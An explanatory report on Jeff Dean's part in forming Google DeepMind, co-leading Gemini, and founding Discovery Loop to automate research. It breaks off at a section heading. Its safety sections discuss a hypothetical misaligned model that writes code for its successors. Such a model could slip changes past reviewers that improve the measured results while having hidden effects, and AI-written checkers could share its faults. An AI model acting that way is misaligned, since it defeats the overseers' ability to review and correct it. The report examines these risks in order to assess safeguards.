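# Jeff Dean's role in the Google DeepMind merger and as Gemini co-lead

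## The April 2023 merger as announced and reported

Jeff Dean (born 1968) is an American computer scientist who joined Google in 1999, according to *Jeff Dean*, a profile page from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. He helped build MapReduce, Bigtable and Spanner, systems for processing and storing data across large numbers of machines, and later TensorFlow, a software framework for building neural networks. In 2011 he co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, as he recounts in Google Research's *Jeffrey Dean*, and from 2018 he led all of the company's AI research. He became Google's chief scientist in April 2023, and he also became one of the technical leads of Gemini, its family of general-purpose AI models. He left in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop with his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the departure in *The next chapter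 of our AI momentum* with Demis Hassabis, who was moving from running Google DeepMind, the company's AI unit, to chairing it.

On 20 April 2023 Google announced that it was merging Google Brain with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had owned for nine years, to form Google DeepMind. Dean became chief scientist as part of the merger.

### Two groups and a competitor

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million, its largest European purchase up to then, as The Next Web noted. DeepMind still ran as a separate company under Alphabet, Google's parent. Hassabis explained why in a July 2023 interview with The Verge, *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle*. He said the terms of the sale were that DeepMind would pursue general AI, meaning a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, and use AI to speed up science.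 It became famous for AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at the board game Go, and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It also had an applied team that worked with Google's product groups. One early project cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by nearly 30 per cent.

Google Brain was part of Google Research, the company's wider research organisation, and worked closer to Google's products. The Next Web credited the group with the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT and most other language models. By 2023 Dean no longer ran Brain day to day. AI Business' *Google Moves to Consolidate AI Brainpower* named Zoubin Ghahramani as its leader, while Dean headed Google Research. The Decoder was less precise, calling Dean the previous head of Google Brain.

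The Next Web described the two groups as internal rivals. Hassabis told The Verge that they had worked together on many projects over the decade and that their cultures were more alike than outsiders had reported, though earlier in the conversation he had called the cultures "quite different".

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and Google's management reportedly declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. Google already had the technology but had been more careful than OpenAI about who could try it. Fortune (2023) reported that the novelist Robin Sloan had tested a similar writing assistant from Google's researchers before ChatGPT came out and found it of little use. Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, and Google responded in March 2023 with its own chatbot, Bard.

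When asked whether the merger was a reaction to all this, Hassabis agreed that the events happened in that order but called the connection indirect. He said the leading laboratories all had language models of roughly equal ability and were surprised by how much the public wanted to use one. That demand, he said, persuaded Google's leaders that AI had left its research phase and that they should streamline the company's efforts. This explanation is flattering to Google, which had just lost the initiative, but Sloan's experience partly fits it, since Google did have a working assistant before ChatGPT appeared.

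The April announcement also formalized collaboration that had already begun. In February Alphabet said it would stop reporting DeepMind under "Other Bets", its category for ventures outside Google's main business, because DeepMind was working more with the rest of the company. *An update on certain reporting and disclosure topics in our Q1 2023* (2023) gives the same reason. In March The Information reported that Brain and DeepMind were already working together on a secret project called Gemini, according to The Decoder's coverage of the merger.

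It is harder to establish who pushed for that structure. The Verge's interviewer, Nilay Patel, suggested that Pichai had simply decided it himself. Hassabis replied that Pichai and the leaders of the groups concerned had discussed how mature the systems had become, what products they might make possible and how much computing power the work would need. In his note to staff on the day of the merger, Hassabis thanked Pichai, Dean and James Manyika, then Google's senior vice president for technology and society, as partners in coordinating the work "over recent months". Dean was therefore involved in the preparations, but the note is not evidence that the merger was his idea.

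Compute seems to have been a bigger reason for the merger than the first announcement indicated. In April, Pichai wrote only that Google's computing resources would support the new team. Five days later, in Alphabet's *2023 Q1 Earnings Call* (2023), he spoke of "pooled" resources. By July, Hassabis was talking about removing overlapping projects and saying that even a company of Google's size needed to choose which projects to pursue. In Fortune (2026), he said directly that Google had not had enough compute for two frontier projects, meaning two attempts to build models at the highest level of capability.

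### What each post controlled

*Google DeepMind*, by Pichai and Hassabis, made public what Google's leaders had told employees earlier on 20 April. In his message, Pichai divided the work among three people.

Hassabis became chief executive of Google DeepMind, responsible for developing Google's most capable general AI systems. In his note *Announcing Google DeepMind* (Hassabis, 2023), he wrote that Eli Collins would join his leadership team as vice president of product, and that Ghahramani would move from Brain and report to Koray Kavukcuoglu, a long-standing DeepMind researcher. Kavukcuoglu would also lead a new Scientific Board, with members from across the organisations, to oversee the unit's research progress and direction.

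Manyika took over Google Research, which lost Brain but kept most of its other work, including quantum computing, the theory of algorithms, security, health, climate and responsible AI. He also continued to run the technology and society teams.

Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai and serving both Google Research and Google DeepMind. He was to "help set" the direction of Google's AI research alongside Hassabis, and to "head up" its most critical and strategic technical projects. The first was a series of powerful multimodal models, which can handle several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound. Those models were Gemini, which Hassabis described to The Verge in July as the next generation of Google's large multimodal models.

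The announcement gave both Hassabis and Dean a claim to the same work. Hassabis led the development of the most capable systems, which in 2023 most obviously meant the multimodal models. Dean led the project to build those models, but he reported to Pichai, while the researchers from both groups now belonged to a unit headed by Hassabis. Such an arrangement can work if the people in it get on, and Hassabis wrote warmly of the partnership. But neither he nor Pichai said who would decide if Hassabis and Dean disagreed, for example over how much testing a model needed or when to release it. The announcement is therefore good evidence that Dean had technical charge of the first big project, but it does little to show that he could approve or stop a launch.

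Dean also had a smaller say through the Scientific Board, as one of five people Hassabis named to choose its members. The others were Hassabis himself, Kavukcuoglu, Ghahramani and Legg. Three of the five came from DeepMind.

### "Elevated", or out of management

Pichai called the chief scientist's role "elevated". But the same day, the Bloomberg story *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that Dean would move out of management and would not oversee large teams. It cited two people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously because Google had not authorised them to discuss internal business.

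Most of the claim follows from what Google itself published. Dean had headed Google Research, which included Brain. In his message, Pichai put Hassabis in charge of Brain and Manyika in charge of the rest, which left Dean with no part of the organisation he used to run. The two anonymous sources add that he was not getting another organisation of similar size. Their account deserves some suspicion, because people who speak anonymously about a reorganisation often have a stake in how it looks.

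"Elevated" may still be a fair word for his rank. Bloomberg and Google agree that he reported to the chief executive, and his remit covered two organisations that now had separate heads. But Pichai did not explain what the role was elevated above, and a company announcing that a senior figure has lost his staff has good reason to choose a kind word. Both descriptions can be true, because a person can gain standing while losing nearly all of his staff.

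Although Dean moved out of management, Pichai put him in charge of the models Google was relying on to compete with OpenAI. A technical lead can greatly influence how a model is built without managing anyone, but ordinarily lacks direct control over hiring, budgets and the teams that carry out tests. Those powers matter most in determining who was responsible for safety. Neither Pichai's message nor Bloomberg's report makes clear whether Dean sought the change or merely accepted it.

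### Faster and safer

Google promised that the merged unit would speed up the company's progress in AI and help build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Pichai and Hassabis each made both promises, and Pichai repeated them to investors on the earnings call.

Google's leaders gave understandable reasons for expecting the merger to speed up work. It combined two groups of researchers and gave them shared compute. Hassabis told staff that the unit needed to work faster, collaborate more closely and simplify its decision-making. Bringing the product lead into his team shortened the path from research to Google's services. By July he also cited the removal of duplicate work, and he expected a unified organisation by the end of the summer.

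Neither Pichai nor Hassabis named a safety mechanism in his message. They mentioned no test that a model would have to pass, no reviewer with the power to delay a release, and no staff or compute set aside for safety. The Scientific Board comes closest, but Hassabis gave it research progress and direction to oversee, and did not mention risk. Pichai mentioned Responsible AI only as one of the fields that would stay with Google Research, separate from the people building the models. Google DeepMind may have had its own safety researchers, but the one team Pichai identified with the subject reported to Manyika. Dean was the only executive in the announcement with a formal role in both organisations, which would have made him a natural link between them, but Pichai did not give him that task.

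Hassabis wrote that building ever more general AI safely means solving some of the hardest scientific and engineering problems of the time, and that the company needed speed, collaboration and simpler decisions to do that. This is the start of an argument that speed and safety support each other, because both depend on solving hard technical problems. If safety is mainly a research problem, putting more talent and compute in one place should help. But if it also depends on time for testing, or on someone being in a position to object, simpler decision-making could make AI less safe, since one way to simplify a decision is to let fewer people hold it up.

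A stronger argument for the merger, which neither message contains, is that two groups competing inside one company may rush each other, and two lines of frontier models need two sets of tests. Merging the groups would ease both problems, but the argument only works if Google put some of the effort it saved into testing.

Pichai was a little more specific on the earnings call. He said that Google's AI Principles, its published commitments on how it would develop and use AI, remained at the core of its work. He gave one example of a safeguard, Perspective API, a tool that helps identify and reduce toxic text in language models' training data. The tool had a narrow purpose, already existed, and would have worked just as well without the merger.

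Alba and Love recalled a Bloomberg story from the day before the merger, in which Google workers said the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT. The complaints were about the rush to release generative AI products, not the merger itself, and they are one side of an argument within a very large workforce. But if they were accurate, Google was already giving up some caution for speed in the same week that Pichai promised more of both.

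DeepMind had set a better precedent for outside review with AlphaFold. Hassabis told The Verge that before releasing AlphaFold's protein structures, the laboratory consulted more than 30 experts, including biologists, bioethicists and biosecurity specialists. They judged that the benefits far outweighed the risks, and their advice led DeepMind to make small changes to which structures it released. However, AlphaFold was a specialised tool used mostly by scientists, while the models Dean was now to lead were meant for products with billions of users.

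## How Gemini was led, from the co-leads' accounts and technical reports

In a February 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Dean traced Gemini to a short memo he wrote while Brain and DeepMind were still separate. At the time, he said, teams in Brain and elsewhere in Google Research were working on large language models, and other teams there on multimodal ones. DeepMind had its own language model, Chinchilla, and a model for images and text, Flamingo. In the memo, Dean called it "stupid" to divide the company's compute and its best people among all these projects. He proposed a single effort to train one model that would be multimodal from the start and good at everything.

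He told the story again in May 2026, in a Google video with Koray Kavukcuoglu, transformer co-inventor Noam Shazeer, and Oriol Vinyals, who had worked at Brain before leading language model research at DeepMind. The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* is an edited transcript of the conversation. This time Dean described the memo as half a page long instead of one page, and said "silly" instead of "stupid". He also named PaLM and PaLM 2 as the language models he had been helping to steer on Google's side. The transcript is unreliable about who is speaking. For example, it attributes a joke about having twins to Vinyals in the opening minute and to Shazeer a few minutes later. But the story of the memo matches what Dean said in February, so there is little doubt that he is the one telling it.

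Dean said in May that Google should probably release the memo, so it was still unpublished then. He didn't say in either interview when he wrote it. Vinyals put the start of Gemini in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. The memo's date matters because Dean had seen the problem early if he wrote it before ChatGPT, but was one of many people at Google who wanted a change if he wrote it afterwards.

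Dean told Latent Space that the memo was the origin of Gemini and that it had worked. Hassabis had described discussions between Pichai and the heads of the groups. Both accounts can be true, since a memo from the head of Google Research could easily have started those discussions. But the evidence for the memo's effect is Dean's own account, and the interviewer in May, Logan Kilpatrick, works for Google DeepMind. The memo's argument has better support, because Hassabis also said in 2026 that Google had lacked the compute for two frontier projects.

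Dean chose the name as well, after someone had proposed another. He thought the two organisations were like twins coming together, and *Gemini* is Latin for "twins". He also liked the link to NASA's Project Gemini, which prepared for the Apollo Moon missions.

Latent Space's hosts asked Dean about another explanation for Google's slow start. A former OpenAI executive who later worked at Google had argued that OpenAI was willing to bet everything on one project, while everyone at Brain had a quota of compute. Dean said he would "somewhat agree", then turned to the memo. His own complaint was that whole teams duplicated each other's work, which individual quotas could worsen but did not fully explain. In Brain's early years, quotas had hardly mattered to people who knew Dean. Vinyals recalled that when a project ran out of processors, Dean would change a number on an internal website and double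 the project's capacity.

### The case for one model

A simple calculation shows what splitting compute can cost. It is only an illustration, and the numbers do not come from Google.

The Gemini Team followed DeepMind's Chinchilla research in deciding how much data to use for its largest models, according to *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first generation. That research found that, as compute increases, the best results come from increasing a language model's size and its training data at about the same rate. Because the compute needed for training is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of data, each grows roughly with the square root of compute.

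If two groups each get half of the compute, each can train a model about 71% as large on 71% as much data, because the square root of one half is about 0.71. In May, Shazeer compared one unified team with five small ones. With five equal shares of the compute, each team could train a model about 45% as large on 45% as much data.

A model 71% as large is not 71% as capable, and the difference in quality may be much smaller than the difference in size. The rule also doesn't fit the smaller Gemini models, which the Gemini Team deliberately trained on much more data than the rule suggests so that they would perform better but still need little compute to run. And the calculation leaves out people, who were the other half of Dean's complaint.

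Its biggest omission is the value of groups that do research independently. The Chinchilla rule itself came from DeepMind. The Gemini Team wrote that Gemini's image processing drew on Flamingo, also from DeepMind, and on CoCa and PaLI, two models from Google Research. Merging the groups brought these ideas together, as Dean wanted, but they existed because separate groups had pursued their own projects. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, an interview the two gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dean said that better algorithms, designs and data had contributed at least as much to new generations of models as hardware and scale. If he is right, a company that pools its compute also has to make sure that people can still try unusual ideas.

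Even so, pooling looks like the right choice for the largest training runs. Vinyals argued that one powerful model would be a big advance on the many separate machine learning models already in Google's products. Kavukcuoglu said that AI research had once been mostly academic exploration, but that projects of this size needed focus and many people working together. The main drawback Dean mentioned was that the biggest teams were in London and California, with an eight-hour time difference. Google may also have lost some originality, depending on how the single project treated new ideas.

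### How work entered the model

Dean and Shazeer told Patel how the team tests research ideas. A researcher first tries an idea on a small model, using a simple copy of the code that is easy to change. Dean recommended doing this at a thousandth of full scale. The experiment might take an hour or two, and Shazeer's ideal was to have an idea in the morning and some results by the end of the day. Most ideas go no further. The team tries the promising ones on larger models, one at a time, and then combines those that still work.

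When Patel asked how often improvements fail to work together, Shazeer answered "50% of the time". Dean gave the example of a new way of feeding video into the model, which might interact badly with a new way of updating the model's parameters, the values it learns in training. When improvements conflict, the team tries to find the cause and drops what it cannot fix. Shazeer said they also want to keep the system simple, because complexity slows the work and adds risk, but every researcher naturally wants his own invention included. This trial and error is impossible at the largest scale. Shazeer said each run at that scale is in effect a single experiment, and the best they can do is put brilliant people in a room to work out why it is or is not working.

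Improvements also compete for room in the training data. Dean told Latent Space that adding data from 200 more languages would make Gemini better at those languages but perhaps worse at multimodal reasoning or at a less common programming language such as Perl. The team measures progress with internal tests that it keeps out of the training data. Dean likes tests on which models initially score no more than about 30%, and sees little benefit in working on a test once they reach about 95%.

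This method limits what any one leader, including Dean, can impose. Kavukcuoglu said in May that Dean had always wanted to build a more flexible kind of model, but that the existing design had so far done better in experiments. Dean had described a similar idea to Latent Space in February, in which a main model could call on separate modules for subjects such as health or robotics when needed. Dean proposed Gemini but apparently could not get his preferred design into it, so experimental results probably counted for more than rank.

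However, small experiments favour changes that suit the current design and show a benefit early. A very different design might need a large run before it beats the old one, and in a unified project researchers can ask only one group for the compute. This is the strongest reason to think the merger had a scientific downside, though no one can know what a separate DeepMind or Brain would have built.

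### Credits and responsibilities

Dean's formal role is clearest in the credits of *Gemini*, the first Gemini report, from December 2023. They list Dean and Vinyals as overall technical leads, "responsible for the technical direction of the overall Gemini effort", and describe their contributions as equal. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu were program leads, responsible for organisation. Dozens of other people led work on particular areas, such as text, images, data and evaluation. Jilin Chen led safety and Eli Collins led product. A later version of the report keeps Dean and Vinyals in the same roles and adds leaders for the Gemini app and for post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from the main body of data.

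These credits show that Dean did take charge of Gemini's technical direction, as Pichai had announced in April 2023, but he shared the job equally with Vinyals, and two DeepMind executives were in charge of the organisation. The credits do not identify who could approve or delay a release. They list Chen as the dedicated safety lead, but Chen's place on the list does not indicate how much authority the job carried.

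The reports also contain evidence of Dean's influence beyond his title. The Gemini Team trained its first models with Pathways, software that allows one program to control a training run across thousands of chips. Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat helped write the 2022 paper that introduced the system. The team was still using Pathways for *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Hardware failures interrupted that training run several times an hour, but the software could continue with fewer chips and lose only tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more under the earlier approach. The team wrote that the design of Pathways made this feature relatively simple to build.

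Both generations also relied on distillation, a technique that Dean, Vinyals and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2015. In distillation, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a large model assigns to possible answers, which contain more information than the correct answers alone. Vinyals and Dean had originally used it to compress 50 image models, trained on 300 million pictures, into one. For Gemini, it became the way to make small models good enough for products with huge numbers of users. Vinyals was surprised by how well it kept working, as new versions of Flash, Google's faster and cheaper model, repeatedly matched or beat the previous version of the larger Pro model.

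For the later years, interviews are better evidence than contributor lists that Dean was still a co-lead. The Gemini 2.5 report credits more than 3,000 people and lists no role beside Dean's name. In an interview, Patel introduced Dean and Shazeer as two of Gemini's three co-leads, the third being Vinyals. Shazeer said he had joined Google in 2000, 2012 and 2024, and Dean mentioned that the AI conference NeurIPS had taken place the week before, so the interview dates from December 2024. Shazeer must therefore have become a co-lead between his return that year and December.

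By then Dean had known the others for many years. In 2000 he called Shazeer to persuade him to accept a job at Google, then mentored him and shared an office with him for about three and a half years. He helped bring Shazeer back in 2012, and around the same time he persuaded Vinyals to join Brain. He met Kavukcuoglu when Google was considering buying DeepMind. After a day of presentations in London, Dean asked to see the code, and Kavukcuoglu took him through it file by file. Dean no longer managed a large organisation, so these relationships may have been as useful to him as his title.

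By May 2026 the four men had different focuses. Dean was working on future hardware for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Shazeer worked on models, and Vinyals had moved from models to agents, systems that use a model to carry out tasks with many steps. Kavukcuoglu looked after Gemini's overall direction, its place in Google's products and its efficiency. The transcript's speaker labels are muddled, but this summary is clearly Kavukcuoglu's because the speaker names the other three before describing his own work.

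Dean's job sounds narrower here than in the 2023 credits. He and Vinyals were then responsible for the technical direction of the whole project, whereas Kavukcuoglu now described overall direction as his own concern. A friendly conversation is limited evidence, and Kavukcuoglu may have meant products more than research. Hardware also has a large effect on what kind of model Google can afford to offer. Still, the summary is a reason not to assume that Dean was closely involved in every decision about Gemini in 2026, especially decisions about how to test and release it.

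### The departures of 2026

The group broke up soon afterwards. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026. Dean and Vinyals, the remaining co-leads, left on 5 August with Ghemawat and Quoc Le, another senior Google researcher, to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific research. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that Google named a new head for Gemini 4, the next generation of the model, on the same day.

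The split appears to have been friendly. Alphabet agreed to invest in Discovery Loop and provide it with cloud computing, according to a Chinese financial news report, 华尔街见闻's *Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕，携三位顶尖科学家离职创业，Kavukcuoglu接棒Gemini 4*. The timing was still bad for Google. A new version of Gemini had put the company ahead the previous autumn, but OpenAI and Anthropic had since overtaken it, and Google had not yet released its latest flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro. Its shares fell by as much as 5% during the day.

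Kavukcuoglu took over Gemini 4 and most of Hassabis's management duties. Another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *谷歌AI一夜巨震，Gemini换帅，首席科学家带三个大牛出走创业* (2026), listed his new responsibilities as Gemini model development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers. He became a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai. Besides chairing Google DeepMind, Hassabis became chief scientist of Alphabet. He told staff that he would keep advising Kavukcuoglu on models and research, and that Gemini 4 was going well.

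## What Dean has said about responsible development

While co-leading Gemini, Dean discussed AI safety at some length with Patel, in the interview that he and Shazeer recorded in December 2024 and Patel published in February 2025. Patel was mostly interested in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that improves the next ones, and the cycle repeats. Dean has since left Google to found a company that automates AI research, so his answers matter more now than they did then.

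### The exchange with Patel

Patel described two possible futures. In one, AI improves slowly over a couple of decades, and a company can fix its mistakes in the next version. In the other, models become good enough at AI research to speed up their own development, and the two years between Gemini 4 and Gemini 5 are the most important in human history. He asked how the second possibility affected Dean and Shazeer's approach to their work.

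Shazeer leaned towards the second future, but Dean didn't pick one. He expected the next few generations of models to keep getting much better. In his example, models would go from splitting a simple task into ten parts and succeeding 80% of the time to splitting a very high-level task into 100 or 1,000 parts and succeeding 90% of the time. He wanted society to get the full benefit of this in areas like education and healthcare, but he worried about misinformation and automated hacking and wanted as many safeguards as possible. He thought Google's AI principles were "a pretty nice framework" for deciding how widely to make better systems available.

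Patel thought misinformation was the easy case, because Google could redo the post-training of Gemini 3 if it went badly. He was more worried about a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal its developers didn't intend, writing the code for its successors. Within a couple of years there might be millions of copies of a programmer as good as Dean, all working towards the wrong goal, and that would be much harder to undo.

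Dean said he was somewhere between people who expect AI to overwhelm humanity and people who see nothing to worry about. In his view, both camps tend to assume that AI will develop however it develops. He would rather "shape and steer" its use towards the benefits and, through policy and technical safeguards, away from computers taking unlimited control. He called this an engineering problem and cited aircraft software as a model, which engineers have learned to develop rigorously despite the risks.

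The comparison helps by turning a general fear into practical work, such as writing down what a system must never do and testing whether it does it. But as Patel pointed out, nobody leaves a Boeing 737 in a box with a lot of computing power for two years and takes out version 1,000. Aviation also became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers then changed their aircraft. That method requires recoverable mistakes, and Patel was worried about a mistake that might not be recoverable. Regulators can also ground an aircraft, and Dean didn't say who should have that power over a model.

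Patel tried again, asking Dean to imagine a million evil versions of himself. Dean asked where the training data would come from. Patel then asked more concretely what they would want to know for sure, and what test they would run, before letting Gemini 4 write their AI code. He added that checking the code with other models would be of limited help, because AI would eventually write much of the checkers' code too.

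Dean said a person should stay in charge of what goes into the system. AI could explore ideas for new algorithms and collect the results, and researchers would then decide whether to add each change to the core code, so the system could improve itself "with human oversight". He contrasted this with a system that goes "full-on self-improving" while nobody looks at what it is doing. He also wanted developers to study how a system was likely to behave and not deploy it if it looked harmful. He said the problem was far from easy, but that he believed people could make these systems safe.

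A little later, Dean mentioned another safeguard. A company that offers a model through its own interface can see how people use the model and limit what it will do.

The human decision is the best of these answers because it applies to the feedback loop itself, letting someone reject a change before the next generation inherits it. It also rules out full autonomy, the most extreme version of the idea. Dean had argued against full autonomy well before September 2026, when Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* quoted a physics professor who called it "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

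Patel had asked for a test, but Dean described a point at which someone makes a decision. That person still needs some way to tell a good change from a bad one. Researchers normally accept a new algorithm if it improves the results, but a misaligned model could suggest changes that improve the results and also have some other effect that nobody is measuring. To catch that, a reviewer would have to understand the change in depth or have a trustworthy measure of harm, and Patel had just said that AI would be helping to write the measures.

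Shazeer replied that recognising a problem is easier than generating the text that contains it, so models should be able to check themselves and one another. This is plausible for many kinds of error, but less convincing when the checker and the model it checks had similar training, since they might share the same fault.

The interface mostly addresses a different risk from the one Patel raised. It lets a company limit what customers do with a model, but in Patel's scenario the model is working inside the company, on the company's own code, perhaps before any customer has seen it. The conversation also shifted to people misusing AI. Shazeer said he was against letting somebody take a model and create a million evil software engineers, and Dean agreed, but Patel had asked about AI that goes wrong without anyone misusing it.

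Dean therefore answered part of the objection. He offered a way to stop a bad change but not a way to recognise one, and he didn't say what Google could do if it discovered one several generations later.

### What "Shaping AI" proposes

To explain his middle position, Dean mentioned a paper he had co-written, which he called "Shaping AI". *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) argues that people who work on AI should deliberately direct it towards the common good and support neither a hands-off approach nor excessive regulation. Its nine authors worked on it for nine months and interviewed about two dozen experts, including John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, and Barack Obama.

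Dean and his co-authors would rather have AI help people do their jobs than replace them, and they want it to take over the drudgery first. They also want developers to aim for fields where higher productivity creates jobs, which happens when lower prices lead people to buy much more. Programmers became far more productive between 1970 and 2020, yet the United States had 11 times as many of them at the end. In American farming, the number of jobs fell by three quarters between 1940 and 2020, because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. The authors add that AI may do the most good in countries short of doctors and other experts. In high-stakes fields, they ask for rigorous trials before wide use and monitoring afterwards.

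Cuéllar and colleagues then propose 18 milestones, such as a tool that checks journalists' drafts for mistakes and a practical procedure for auditing AI systems. They plan a prize of at least $1 million for each, and want people who became rich through computing to fund them. They give detailed rules for only one prize, which is for a three-to-six-month training course for full-time workers earning $30,000 a year or less. At least half of the students must finish the course, and at least half of those who finish must then earn at least $15,000 more a year. The organisers must also show at least 100 successes. The target is ambitious but not unreasonable, because a course could win even if only a quarter of its students got the raise.

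The paper recommends that governments use existing law wherever possible and write new rules to fill the gaps. One gap is the use of the most advanced models to run critical infrastructure, for which the paper calls for credible safety testing, backups and fail-safes.

This is a reasonable programme for AI in schools, hospitals and workplaces, but it has little to do with Patel's question. Cuéllar and colleagues say they focus on current and near-term systems, and they set aside artificial general intelligence after noting that progress towards it may accelerate both the benefits and the risks. Dean reasonably cited the paper to show his general attitude, but it doesn't contain a plan for a model that helps to build its successor.

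One passage in the paper bears on what Dean did next. It discusses a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a powerful AI could carry out and direct nearly everything biologists do. The paper turns this into a milestone called a "scientist's AI collaborator", and explains that the idea of a collaborator was chosen to keep a human involved, for safety as well as cost.

### Discovery Loop

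In the May 2026 Google video with the other Gemini leaders, Dean predicted that models would generate parts of Gemini under researchers' guidance, an arrangement close to the one he had described to Patel. Three months later he launched Discovery Loop, whose only business is automating research.

On its website, Discovery Loop describes research as a loop in which someone proposes an experiment, runs it, studies the results and tries again. The company wants AI to run thousands of these experiments in parallel. It is starting with machine learning research and will use the results to improve its own technology. Dean wrote in his launch posts that "we're going to be our own first customers". Later, the company hopes to work on goals such as better medicines and cheaper solar power. Dean's posts were reprinted in *Radical Reads* by Jacobs, who runs Radical Ventures, one of the two firms that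 led the company's first funding round.

Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised on the launch, describes the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of other people it affects and the public benefit named in its charter. This gives them more freedom to put the public ahead of profit, but it doesn't require any particular safety test. Dean (2026) emphasises speed, writing in *Our Seed Round* that the company wants people everywhere to gain from scientific and technical advances "much faster", and a director could sincerely pursue that purpose but still move too quickly.

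The company is unlikely to run short of money. In that post, on 2 December 2026, Dean announced that it had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 people. The investors include Alphabet and more than 200 individuals, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Dean's co-author on distillation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* that the company didn't disclose its valuation. Business Insider had reported in August that it was discussing a valuation of around $10 billion.

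The post covers hiring and infrastructure at length but not safety. Dean doesn't mention tests for dangerous capabilities, outside review or limits on what the automated loops may change. The hope stated on the website, that the company's AI will be a "deeply positive, empowering force for humanity", is a goal rather than a safeguard. FutureSearch (2026), in what appears to be an AI-written assessment, found no publicly identified safety, alignment or policy staff at the company as of 16 October.

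None of this shows that Discovery Loop neglects safety. Funding announcements rarely discuss safety, the company was two months old in October, and a researcher who works on safety may have a general job title, as FutureSearch acknowledges. But a company that automates AI research has more reason than most to explain how it checks the results, especially since its chief executive has publicly said what the check should be.

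One of its main investors, Radical Ventures, writes in *our investment in discovery loop* that the AI systems will propose hypotheses, test them, analyse the results and iterate, "all without human intervention". This seems to conflict with the check Dean described to Patel, but the two could still be compatible if the AI runs the experiments by itself and a person then decides which improvements to keep.

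Dean's own post leaves the matter open. He writes that the company's infrastructure allows it to "automatically improve our systems" based on experimental results. He may mean that improvements go in without anyone approving them, or only that AI prepares them for a person to approve. He also says the company built its own version control system, which tracks changes to code, and has complete control over how those changes are authored. That system would be an obvious place to require human approval, but he doesn't say whether the company does.

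### How fast the loop can go

Dean discussed recursive self-improvement again at Stanford HAI's conference on the future of AI, in a conversation with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and one of his investors. The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech reported their conversation on 6 November 2026. Li complained that Silicon Valley uses the term too loosely, and asked how much of the talk about endless acceleration had a technical basis.

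Dean describes an AI system's improvement as recursive when the system gets better at doing research and then uses that ability to improve itself further. He gave the example of a system that tries out different designs for a model that reads MRI scans and keeps the most accurate one. He wouldn't call this recursive, because the scan reader gets better but the system that ran the experiments is no better at research than before.

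By this definition, Discovery Loop is at least trying to build a recursive system. Dean wrote in December that its agents were working on the company's own models and infrastructure. "It's early, but we're starting to close the loop", he wrote. If those models also run the experiments, each improvement could help find the next one.

He told Li that such a loop can't become infinitely fast. Automation saves time. If an experiment finishes at two in the morning, a researcher might not look at it until eight, while an automated system can start the next one immediately. But computers still have to train each model, and the system has to store and analyse the results before it can choose what to do next.

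In a hypothetical case, an experiment takes 18 hours and then waits six hours for a researcher, so each cycle takes a day. Removing the wait cuts the cycle to 18 hours, so the company can do a third more experiments in a row. No delays are then left to remove, but the company could still make the experiments shorter, run more of them in parallel or get better at choosing which to run. A research system might learn to do these things.

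Dean is right that there is a limit, but it could be a long way off. His argument is a good answer to Li's question about infinite acceleration, but a weaker one to Patel, who was worried about a couple of years of very rapid progress, which would be fast enough to cause trouble.

The article also cites a 5 November estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought the use of AI in research was probably an important reason, but that AI could not yet do major research by itself at the key stages of training. The speedup is far from infinite, but it means that two years of progress at the earlier rate takes less than 13 months, which leaves people less time to notice a problem.

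### Whether people can keep up

Dean's safeguard depends on people having time to make the decisions. He says Discovery Loop has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, which seems to be a running total, since he said at Stanford that about 20 were active.

If, for example, each of 5,000 loops produced one proposed change that took a person 30 minutes to review, the reviews would take 2,500 hours, more than one person's working year. Completing them in the 17 weeks between the company's launch and Dean's post would require about four full-time reviewers, which a company with 43 people and $1.2 billion can manage. Ten times as many loops over the same period would require about 37 reviewers, leaving about six people for all other work.

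The real numbers could be much lower, because many loops probably produce nothing worth keeping and some changes take a minute to approve. They could also be higher, since half an hour isn't long to understand a new learning algorithm and look for side effects.

The company's plans make the problem harder. Dean said at Stanford HAI's conference that the long-term goal was to make experts 20 to 50 times as productive. If a researcher now spends 5% of the week checking results, spending the same time on each result would take the whole week at 20 times the output and two and a half weeks at 50 times.

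The natural solution is to have AI pass on only the most important proposals. If it passed on one in ten, the 2,500 hours would fall to 250. A person would still make the final decision, as Dean wanted, but AI would decide which changes that person saw. Patel's question about who checks the checkers would apply to the nine in ten proposals that no person saw.

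## The public record of Gemini releases

In April 2023 Pichai and Hassabis promised safer AI but did not name a mechanism for achieving it. Google published an outline of one when it released the first Gemini models that December. That outline and the test results and rules that followed describe what the organisation did, and are evidence about Dean only where they name him.

### The first release

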